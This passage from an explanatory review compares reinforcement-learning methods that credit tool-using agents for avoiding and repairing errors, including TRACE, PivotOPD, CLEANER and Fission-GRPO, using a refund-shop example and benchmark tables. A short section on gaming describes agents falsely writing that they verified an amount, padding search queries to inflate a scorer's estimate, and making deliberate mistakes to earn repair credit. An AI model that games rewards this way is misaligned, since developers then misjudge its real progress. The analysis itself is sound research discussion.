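Narrowing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.69 because it halves the gap. Narrowing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02, although the absolute change is the same. This score measures progress, not the change in the chance of success, because the agent may later misread a page from which the frozen model can easily predict the answer.

Suppose an agent is looking up when a bridge opened. It tries to open a page with the wrong address, and d stays at 2.0. It corrects the address, finds the date, and d falls to 0.5. Then it misreads the date and answers wrongly. GRPO would give both calls the same negative advantage. With the formula above, the first call gets 0 and the repair gets 1.39, before the program adds the reward for the outcome.

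However, the credit used in training also depends on later calls. A search that finds the right link may not make the answer more predictable until the agent opens the page, so Tao and colleagues average each call's credit with that of the calls that follow it, giving later ones less weight. With a window of two calls and no discount, the wrong address would earn 0.69, half of the repair's own credit. Averaging helps to credit useful searches, but it also gives a mistake part of the credit for its repair.

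The program adds this turn credit to the usual advantage for the outcome, so whether the repair's total is positive depends on how the developer weights the two. The extra computation is modest because the frozen model scores the points in a trace in one batch. The method doesn't require a judge, human labels for each step, or training a second model.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, training with TRACE raised Qwen3-4B's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains over the untrained models show that the whole method works, but they include everything the agents learned from ordinary outcome rewards, so they don't show how much the turn credit contributed.

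TRACE also requires a correct written answer. In the refund shop, success is a change in the database, and there may be several correct ways to tell the customer about it.

### Separate training for avoiding and recovering

*PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to avoid a mistake and, separately, to recover from it. The researchers first studied failures in ALFWorld, the simulated house, where a program can calculate the fewest actions still needed to finish a chore. They call an action a pivotal mistake if it increases that number or makes the chore impossible. Of 262 failed attempts by three Qwen3 models, 155 contained at least one pivotal mistake, and the first typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30.

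They then took the 72 Qwen3-8B failures that contained a pivotal mistake and replayed each one several times, changing what happened at or after the first pivotal mistake.

| Change | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Keep the mistake | 8% |
| Let the model choose again at that turn | 7% |
| Use the best action at one later turn | 17% |
| Use the best action instead of the mistake | 59% |
| Keep the mistake, then use the best action for two turns | 58% |

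Recovering within two turns was about as good as avoiding the mistake. The program choosing those actions knew the full state of the house, which the agent does not know. But He and colleagues later trained agents without that information, and they also recovered from many of these mistakes.

The first two rows show a weakness in measuring credit as the change in the agent's own chance of success. That chance was about 7% before the mistake and 8% after it, so the mistake would get a credit of roughly zero. The chance was already low before the mistake because the model took the same wrong action almost every time it reached that point. The mistake looks harmful only when compared with an action the model hardly ever tried. A good recovery would earn about +0.50, but only if the agent happened to find it.

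Ordinary training rarely finds the best action where a model has made a pivotal mistake. In on-policy distillation, a common method, a student model attempts the task and a teacher model provides a signal for every token the student wrote. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, the share of tasks it failed fell from 79% to 56%, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The model had learned not to repeat the exact mistake, but it still gave the best action a probability below 1% at every one of those turns. Even at a probability of 1%, that action would appear in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts.

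PivotOPD combines group-based reinforcement learning with two additional signals. A larger teacher model reads each finished trace, picks out a few turns that may have gone wrong, and names a better action for each. If the student did something else, the program treats the turn as a pivotal mistake and trains the student as follows:

- To prevent the mistake, a frozen copy of the student receives a hint naming the better action and rescores what the student wrote. Training lowers the probability of tokens that the hint makes less likely and raises that of tokens it makes more likely.
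- To teach recovery, the teacher names a good next action from the situation the mistake created. The frozen copy receives this as a hint and writes a new response. The student then learns to write that response without the hint.

In trace 5, the teacher might flag both the lookup of 1043 and the 400-dollar refund. Prevention would train the agent to look up A-1043 and refund 40 dollars. Recovery would train it to look up A-1043 after seeing the format error, and perhaps to report the overpayment after the wrong refund, even though the agent didn't do so in the original trace.

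The two signals differ in who writes the text the student learns from. When the student learns from its own attempts, the average push towards an action is proportional to the probability the student already gives that action. If the signals are at most 5 in size, an action with a probability of 0.001 gets an average push of at most 0.01. If the hinted copy chooses the same action 80% of the time, the push from recovery training is at least about 4, before the developer weights the two signals.

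He and colleagues compared the method with 13 alternatives. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed or questions answered correctly.

| Student and task | GRPO | Best alternative | PivotOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld | 42.7 | 68.2 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, search questions | 37.7 | 38.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 57.0 | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 35.3 | 90.8 | 93.0 |
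| Qwen3-8B, search questions | 37.5 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 75.0 | 79.7 | 81.9 |

With a model from another family, PivotOPD also raised the share of software problems solved on SWE-Bench Verified by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for standard distillation.

How much recovery training helps depends on how one measures it. On the replayed ALFWorld mistakes, the full method recovered 26.9 percentage points more often than the prevention-only version. But on ordinary ALFWorld tasks, the 1.7B student completed 73.7% with both signals, 72.5% with prevention alone and 64.7% with recovery alone. The prevention-only version used a larger weight for its signal, which may have narrowed the gap between it and the full method. An agent that has learned to avoid its worst mistakes also has fewer of them to recover from. On WebShop's validation tasks, adding recovery raised the best score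 by 21.5 points, so the benefit varies widely between tasks.

Giving the hints at random turns lowered the ALFWorld result to 62.6%, which suggests that the location of the mistake matters. The teacher doesn't always find it. In ALFWorld failures with a known pivotal mistake, the teacher flagged at least one turn within one turn of the first such mistake in 77.8% of cases on average. Flagging the same number of turns at random would have done so in roughly 30%.

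### Ranking only the failures

Some developers give partial credit to whole traces instead of single steps. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report by the Agents-A1 team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a tool-using agent that earns such credit only when it fails. A language model checks each trace against a list of requirements, and the process score is the share the agent met. The advantage of a failed trace is then

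outcome advantage + 0.5 × process advantage

where the process advantage compares its score with those of the other failures in the group. Successful traces get only the outcome advantage. The team argues that they already meet every requirement, so adding the process score would count the same achievement twice. Failures differ in how close they came.

Suppose the refund task requires the agent to find the order and refund exactly 40 dollars. The stuck trace meets neither requirement and trace 5 meets one, so their process advantages are −1 and +1. With ordinary GRPO, their total advantages would be −1.72 and −0.72. Training now discourages the repair in trace 5 less strongly, but it also discourages the 400-dollar refund less strongly. An agent that overpaid by 360 dollars also scores higher than one that did nothing, unless the requirements forbid overpaying.

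This rule is the reverse of Verma's gate, which rewarded good behaviour only when the answer was right. An agent can't add to the reward for a correct refund by making errors on purpose and fixing them. The rule also gives the agent something to learn from when every attempt at a hard task fails. The team chose 64 hard tasks that the agent often came close to completing.

Even when the process advantage is halved, training can still encourage a failed attempt. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds, and one of the seven failures meets more requirements than the other six, which all score the same. The better failure gets −0.38 for the outcome and +1.22 for its process score, a total of +0.85, so training will make everything in that trace more likely, including the mistake that made it fail.

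The reported gains are weak evidence about the effect of this rule. The agent's average on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, rose from 32.5 to 82.5 after both supervised training and reinforcement learning. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* also lists an official score of 81.2 for the same starting model, so most of the improvement may come from differences in how the two groups ran the test.

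### Noise, resets and gaming

A noisy estimate is less useful when the errors that matter are small. A scorer with a few continuations per step can find the wrong refund in trace 5, but it can't reliably tell whether looking up 1043 was a harmless probe or a small slip. TACA reduces the influence of chance by shrinking its comparison of tool use and direct answers when it has few examples of either. PivotOPD gives its prevention signal a weight of only 0.001. He and colleagues argue that flagging a reasonable action by mistake therefore does little harm, and that recovery training at such a turn still teaches the student a good next step.

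Resampling also requires an environment that can return to an earlier point. This is easy in a simulated house, but in a live shop every continuation from the middle of trace 5 could issue another real refund, so ELPO would need a simulator for this task. PivotOPD doesn't need one for the first recovery step, because that step starts from a situation already in the trace and the student can learn the response without anyone carrying it out. Further steps require a copy of the environment. The program repeats the earlier actions in that copy and abandons the recovery if the result differs from the record. One recovery step worked best for WebShop and the search questions, but ALFWorld needed two.

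An agent might also learn to influence the estimate instead of making progress. If a judge checks whether the agent verified the amount, the agent could earn credit by writing that it had. TRACE uses a model that stays frozen during training instead of a judge, but an agent might still make the right answer more predictable by filling its search queries with plausible answers, one of which happens to be correct. Tao and colleagues keep the check on the final answer as part of the reward, which limits how much this trick can earn but doesn't prevent it.

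PivotOPD is less exposed to this because the teacher suggests actions instead of awarding points, so the student gains nothing by making a step look successful. However, the teacher could suggest the wrong action. If it misread the price in trace 5 as 400 dollars, it would train the student to repeat the mistake that cost the shop 360 dollars.

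## Removing failures from the training data, or practising repair

Most of the methods so far assign credit to a trace or a step without changing the record of the attempt. A developer can also change that record before the model learns from it. One option is to delete a failed call once the agent has fixed it, so that the trace looks as if the call had worked the first time. Another is to keep the failed call and have the agent practise fixing it many times.

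### Deleting the failed call

Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *CLEANER*, trained small models to solve problems by writing Python, and edited each trace while the attempt was still running. When a piece of code fails, their method works as follows:

1. The program sets the failure aside and shows the model the error message.
2. The model writes new reasoning and new code. It has up to three attempts to produce code that runs.
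3. The program compares the working code with the code that failed and gives the pair a similarity score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score is 0.5 or more, the program treats the failure as a slip, such as a typing error. It keeps the original reasoning and swaps in the working code.
5. If the score is below 0.5, it assumes that the original plan was wrong and replaces the reasoning as well.
6. The model continues from the edited record, which no longer contains the failure.

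The reward depends only on the final answer. Because the model wrote the fix after seeing an error message, the program recalculates how probable the fix would be without that message. Training then adjusts this probability, so the model learns to write the working code straight away.

In trace 2, the agent looks up 1043 and then A-1043. The two numbers have four characters in common and ten characters in total, which gives a similarity of 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.8. The program would therefore keep the agent's original reasoning and replace 1043 with A-1043. The five refund traces would look like this after cleaning:

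| Trace | Calls after cleaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean | A-1043, refund of 40 dollars | 1 |
| 2. Repaired | A-1043, refund of 40 dollars | 1 |
| 3. Guessing | A-1043, refund of 40 dollars | 1 |
| 4. Stuck | Unchanged, because no retry works | 0 |
| 5. Repaired, then failed | A-1043, refund of 400 dollars | 0 |

The guessing agent finds the right number on the third of its three attempts, so removing the failed calls makes its trace identical to the clean one. This solves one problem with outcome-only rewards, since training no longer reinforces the three invented order numbers. But training doesn't discourage them either, and the agent may still have opened a stranger's order. In trace 5, the correct lookup is still penalised along with the wrong refund.

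Cleaning can also teach the agent to write things it had no way of knowing. Suppose the customer had given her order number as 1043, and the letter A appeared only in the error message. The cleaned trace would show the agent adding the letter with no source for it, and training would reward this. The habit would work in this shop if every order number began with A, but in another shop the agent would be making up an argument. This matters less for Python, because its rules are the same in every task.

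The method also suits Python because rerunning a failed calculation is usually harmless. But if a refund call times out after the money is sent and the agent repeats it, the cleaned record would show one refund although the customer received two. If a correct call fails because the connection dropped, cleaning would remove a sensible retry without teaching the agent a better first call.

### What cleaning achieved

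Xu and colleagues compared their method with the same training without the editing. GPQA consists of difficult science questions and LiveCodeBench of programming problems.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, ordinary | Qwen3-4B, CLEANER | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, CLEANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 72.7% | 40.2% | 44.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 59.4% | 67.1% | 27.3% | 31.0% |
| GPQA | 56.9% | 60.2% | 35.9% | 40.0% |
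| LiveCodeBench v6 | 26.6% | 26.8% | 13.0% | 13.1% |

The method achieves this without generating twice as many attempts, which rStar2-Agent does to select cleaner successes. But the 4B model's gains are partly due to the test conditions, because the program was still deleting its failures during the test and did not do so for the ordinary model. Without these deletions, the CLEANER model scored 72.1% on AIME 2024 and 64.6% on AIME 2025.

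The learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model, also affects the results. At half the rate, ordinary training reached 63.3% on AIME 2025, nearly four points more than in the table and only 1.3 points below the CLEANER model's 64.6%. On AIME 2024, the CLEANER model still beats the better ordinary run by 5.2 points, so the method seems to help, though less consistently than it appears from the headline figures.

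It is also unclear why removing errors helps. Xu and colleagues give two reasons for doing it. One is that outcome-only rewards reinforce failed calls in successful traces. The other is that broken code and long error messages clutter the conversation and mislead the model. CLEANER removes both problems, because the model continues from the edited record, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

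### Whether cleaning costs repair skill

A model that learns only from cleaned traces might forget how to respond to an error message. Xu and colleagues left 30% of the traces unedited when they trained Qwen2.5-7B so that it would keep its ability to debug. They don't report a run without the unedited traces, so there is no evidence on whether this was necessary or whether 30% is the right amount.

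The paper counts failed calls per trace but doesn't measure how often the trained model repairs one. Even the error count is hard to interpret, because the editing removes failures from the traces. If the count comes from the edited traces, it would fall even if the model wrote as much broken code as before.

The test without rollback is the closest substitute, because the model has to deal with its own error messages. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on AIME 2024 and 2.5 points on AIME 2025. This is reassuring about overall performance, but it could mean either that the model still repairs its code or that its code rarely fails.

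The researchers also tried to use the failures they had deleted. They paired each failed call with its fix and applied Direct Preference Optimization, a method that makes the preferred text in a pair more probable relative to the other. They applied it only to the tokens of the calls, not to the reasoning before them. The model became slightly better at repairing particular pieces of code, but it didn't solve more complex problems, and training eventually collapsed.

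Xu and colleagues suggest that later in training most failures come from faulty reasoning. In that case, penalising only the code doesn't correct the reasoning and may discourage the model from writing complex code. They give no figures for this experiment, so it is weak evidence. But their explanation resembles the concern about error penalties, and the experiment shows that better local repair doesn't necessarily produce more correct answers.

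### Practising on the agent's own errors

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, do the opposite and turn each failed call into an exercise. Their training examples are single decisions, each consisting of a conversation and the correct next call. Training has three stages:

1. The model makes eight attempts at the next call, and ordinary GRPO updates it.
2. The program collects the attempts that don't fully match the correct call and adds an error message to each. For badly formatted calls, the message comes from fixed rules. For other mistakes, a second language model writes it.
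3. The model makes several new attempts from the point just after the error message. GRPO compares these attempts with one another and updates the model again.

The program uses the newest failures first, so the model practises on mistakes it still makes.

Suppose all eight attempts at the refund task look up 1043. Their rewards are equal, so ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. Fission-GRPO adds the message about the order format and samples eight new replies. Suppose six of these look up A-1043 and two repeat 1043. If a correct call scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the six repairs each get an advantage of +0.58 and the two repeats each get −1.73.

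Unlike a recovery bonus, this gives the agent no reason to make mistakes on purpose, because all eight replies start from the same failed lookup.

The model that writes the error messages is given both the failed call and the correct one. Zhang and colleagues instruct it to describe the problem without giving away the answer, and two annotators judged that it did so in 96 of 100 sampled messages. But its messages can be more helpful than a real tool's. In trace 5, it would probably flag the 400-dollar refund as an error, whereas the shop's tool accepts the refund and returns no error. The training therefore teaches an agent to use error messages, but not to notice errors that produce no message. The model may also flag a harmless probe as a mistake because it differs from the expected call.

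### What the practice achieved

Qwen3-8B completed 42.75% of the multi-turn tasks in version 4 of BFCL after ordinary GRPO and 46.75% after Fission-GRPO. Its recovery rate rose by an average of 5.7 points. Zhang and colleagues define recovery rate as the share of tasks with at least one execution error that the agent still completes, so it doesn't count a good repair in a trace that later fails, such as trace 5.

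The rate of success without any errors also rose, by 1.75 points. If that rate is a share of all tasks, 1.75 of the 4 points gained came from tasks the agent completed without an error, and the other 2.25 came from tasks where it recovered from one. The method was designed to teach repair, but a substantial part of its benefit seems to have come from avoiding errors.

The extra practice also required extra updates, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods at equal numbers of updates. With 432 updates, ordinary GRPO scored 41.75% and Fission-GRPO 46.75%. With 312, the scores were 43.75% and 46.12%. More ordinary GRPO training therefore wouldn't have produced the same gain.

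The wording of the error message made a large difference.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Practice with a generic message | Practice with a specific message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.12% | 17.75% | 20.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.38% | 37.25% | 40.87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.75% | 44.00% | 46.75% |

The generic message contained only an instruction to check the format, function name and parameters. Practising with it helped the agent a little, but most of the gain required a message that identified the problem. A shop whose lookup tool returns "order not found" for every failure might therefore benefit less from this kind of training than one whose error messages describe the order format.

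The gains from Fission-GRPO carried over to τ-bench, the simulated shop, where Qwen3-8B completed 51.3% of retail tasks, compared with 39.1% after ordinary GRPO. Another variant of GRPO did slightly better than Fission-GRPO on two of the three parts of τ²-Bench.

One BFCL example shows what the agent may have learned. The agent had moved a log file into another folder and then failed to find it. The model trained with ordinary GRPO guessed a path, then invented a parameter for the file-listing command. The Fission-GRPO model searched for the file, went to the right folder and finished the task. This is a full repair because the model used the error to find out what was wrong before trying again.

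### Practising on constructed errors

Developers can also prepare the mistakes in advance. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) built Tool-Reflection-Bench by damaging correct traces in four ways. They swapped a call with a later one, repeated a tool unnecessarily, substituted the wrong tool or corrupted the arguments. A language model then wrote the error message and a short diagnosis, which two annotators corrected. The original call serves as the repair.

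For the refund shop, an example would contain the failed lookup of 1043 and its error message. The agent would have to write a diagnosis, such as "the order number lacks its prefix", and then look up A-1043. The main reward is

format factor × (w_r × reflection + w_c × calls + w_f × final message) / (w_r + w_c + w_f)

The reflection and final-message scores measure how similar the agent's text is to the reference. The call score is 1 if all the tool names and arguments match and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves out any part that the reference doesn't contain. The format factor falls when the agent omits a part, adds an unwanted one or makes the wrong number of calls. If the result is close to zero, the agent instead gets a small reward based on how similar its whole response is to the reference, so that it has something to learn from early in training.

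The agent can earn points for a good diagnosis even if it then makes the wrong call, because the reflection has its own term.

Su and colleagues trained three models on about 5,000 examples and tested them on about 1,000 others. The table shows how often the first attempt repaired the error, and how often at least one of five attempts did.

| Model | First attempt, before | First attempt, after | Five attempts, before | Five attempts, after |
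|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.6% | 14.9% | 10.6% | 19.5% |

All three models improved, but the best still failed on 85% of its first attempts. If the test, like the reward, requires an exact match with the original call, some of these failures may be reasonable repairs that differ from it. Some constructed errors are also hard to diagnose, such as a sensible call that is made to fail because it comes one turn too early.

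For Llama, training the model to imitate the repairs raised the five-attempt rate to 16.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 26.4% and only prompting the model to reflect gave 12.6%. Overall accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks (version 3) also rose, from 11.00% to 14.88% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.25% to 20.75% for Qwen3-4B. But these gains are measured against the original models, not against models trained on the same tasks without errors, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary practice at calling tools.

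### More persistence, more wrong calls

Repair skill can also change when training doesn't target it. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 short tasks with various disturbances. In one group of tests, the first tool call always returned an error, such as a timeout, a refused login or a notice that a parameter was no longer valid. The model earned full credit if it then made the correct call.

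They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on disturbed examples, which contained typing errors in the user's request, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. None of the examples included an error returned by a tool. The next table compares this version of the model with others. The last column is the accuracy without disturbances minus the reported drop.

| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | No disturbance | After a tool error |
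|---|---|---|
| Before training for tool use | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of undisturbed examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, undisturbed examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, disturbed examples | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The second row suggests a risk in removing failures from training data. The model that learned by imitating undisturbed examples was almost as accurate as before on ordinary tasks, but it nearly stopped recovering from tool errors. Perhaps it had learned that a task ends after one round of calls. Reinforcement learning on undisturbed examples did much less damage. Unlike CLEANER, neither method edits the model's own traces, but the results show that accuracy on ordinary tasks can stay high even when a model gets worse at repairing errors.

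The disturbed examples improved recovery, but they also changed how the model failed. Zhou and colleagues report that the model gave up in 34.2% of failures, down from 47.0%, and made a wrong call in 65.8%, up from 53.0%. The underlying counts are less alarming than these percentages suggest.

| Outcome after a tool error | Undisturbed examples | Disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
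| Gave up | 380 | 240 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |

The trained model gave up 140 fewer times, making 106 more correct calls and 34 more wrong ones. Whether that is better for a shop depends on how much harm a wrong call does. If giving up scores 0 and a correct call scores 1, the trained model is better as long as a wrong call scores above about −3.1. That might be true of a mistaken lookup but not of a mistaken refund.

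The test also favours persistence because the tool fails only once, so repeating the original call earns full credit. After a refused login or a change to the tool's parameters, the same call would normally fail again. Zhou and colleagues describe the improvement as a more persistent retry policy, which is not the same as better diagnosis.

### Practising with faulty tools

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which persisting isn't always right. In some attempts, the original tool still works and the agent can retry. In others, the program blocks that tool throughout and the agent has to use a substitute. In the rest, it blocks every route to a solution, so the agent should stop and hand the case over. Any call to an unblocked tool can also run into a temporary error or return wrong data.

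During training, the agent's prompt included notes about which tools could replace each other, when to retry and how often recovery had succeeded. The table gives the percentage of 402 unseen retail tasks that Qwen3-4B completed. The last column gives the results when substitute tools were added to the shop.

| Agent | No faults | Faults | Faults, with substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
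| Untrained, with notes | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Trained | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Trained, with notes | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

Training added 6.3 points under faults even when the agent no longer had the notes, and it didn't noticeably change performance without faults. But giving the notes to the untrained agent added 16.8 points, so a developer could try better instructions before paying for training. In a separate comparison, standard supervised training and standard GRPO changed performance under faults by less than one point.

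The benefit of training also depended on the type of fault. Among agents that had the notes, training added only 1.0 point for malformed responses and 3.6 for server errors, but 12.5 for changes to a tool's format and 10.5 for false data. Retrying is less likely to help with the last two, so the agents seem to have learned to do more than retry. However, Chen and colleagues trained each model only once and measured completed tasks rather than individual repairs.

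The reward gives no credit for stopping when a task is impossible. An agent that fails can earn at most 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions it made. It gets the same amount whether it stops honestly or keeps trying, unless it repeats calls too often. Chen and colleagues left out a bonus for stopping because it might teach agents to quit too soon, so their results provide little evidence about whether an agent can learn when to give up.

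### Whether the two approaches conflict

CLEANER removes errors from the training data as noise, while the repair methods use them to train the agent to fix its mistakes. The two approaches' results are hard to compare directly because the studies differ in almost every respect.

| Study | Tasks | Model size | Errors in training | Avoiding errors | Repairing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEANER | Mathematics, science and programming with Python | 4B, 7B | The model's own broken code, mostly deleted | Fewer errors in traces, partly due to editing | Not measured |
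| Fission-GRPO | Function calls over several turns | 1.7B to 8B | The model's own wrong calls | Success without errors up 1.75 points (8B) | Recovery rate up 5.7 points (8B) |
| Tool-Reflection-Bench | Function calls | 4B to 8B | Constructed mistakes | Not measured | Higher repair rate |
| AgentRobustBench | Short function-calling tasks | 3B | Disturbed inputs, no tool errors | Not measured | Correct calls after an error up 8.9 points |
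| Bench2Robust | Customer service | 4B, 8B | Injected tool faults | No clear change without faults | Tasks completed under faults up 6.3 points (4B) |

CLEANER improved accuracy on problems where the only tool runs Python and the model causes most failures. The other studies involve errors that better calls can't always prevent, such as outages. The studies therefore appear to conflict partly because their agents need different training.

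Suppose 40% of an agent's first calls fail because of its own mistakes, and it repairs half of them, leaving 20% of first calls unrepaired. If removing failures from the training data halves the mistakes but also cuts the repair rate from 50% to 20%, only 16% remain unrepaired. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the agent has kept its ability to repair mistakes.

Now suppose another 10% of calls fail because of the servers. Before cleaning, 25% of calls fail and stay unrepaired. After cleaning, 30% of calls fail and the agent repairs only a fifth of them, so 24% stay unrepaired. Cleaning loses almost all its benefit because it can't reduce the servers' failures. If the agent lost its repair skill entirely, all 30% would stay unrepaired, which is worse than before cleaning.

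Measuring recovery by the share of mistakes repaired can also make preventing mistakes look like a loss of repair skill. Suppose an agent makes 30 easy mistakes and repairs 80% of them, and makes 10 hard ones and repairs 20%. Its recovery rate is 65%. If training prevents 25 of the easy mistakes, the rate falls to 40%, although the agent is just as good at repairing each kind. A fair comparison has to put the agents being compared in the same situation after the same error, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues did in their study of outcome rewards.

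Fission-GRPO provides the best evidence that an agent can get better at both avoiding errors and recovering from them, since its rates of error-free success and recovery rose together. The gains are modest and come from one set of benchmark tasks. Bench2Robust also found better performance under faults, with no clear loss elsewhere. Sakib's agents, however, did slightly worse with working tools after practising with faulty ones.

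The two approaches are also compatible in principle, because neither needs to reward the original mistake. Trace 2 can teach the agent to look up A-1043 both when it has only the customer's message and when it also has a failed lookup of 1043 and the resulting error. CLEANER trains the model only on the first case and discards the context for the second, although the model has already written the repair in that context. A developer could keep both examples with little extra work.

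None of these studies tested that combination. PivotOPD comes close, since it trains prevention and recovery separately, but it relies on a larger teacher model. A direct test would train copies of the same model on data with none, some or all of the repaired failures deleted, then measure how often each copy's calls fail and how often it repairs a fixed set of errors. Until someone runs that test, keeping some unedited repairs seems the safer choice for agents that will use unreliable tools.
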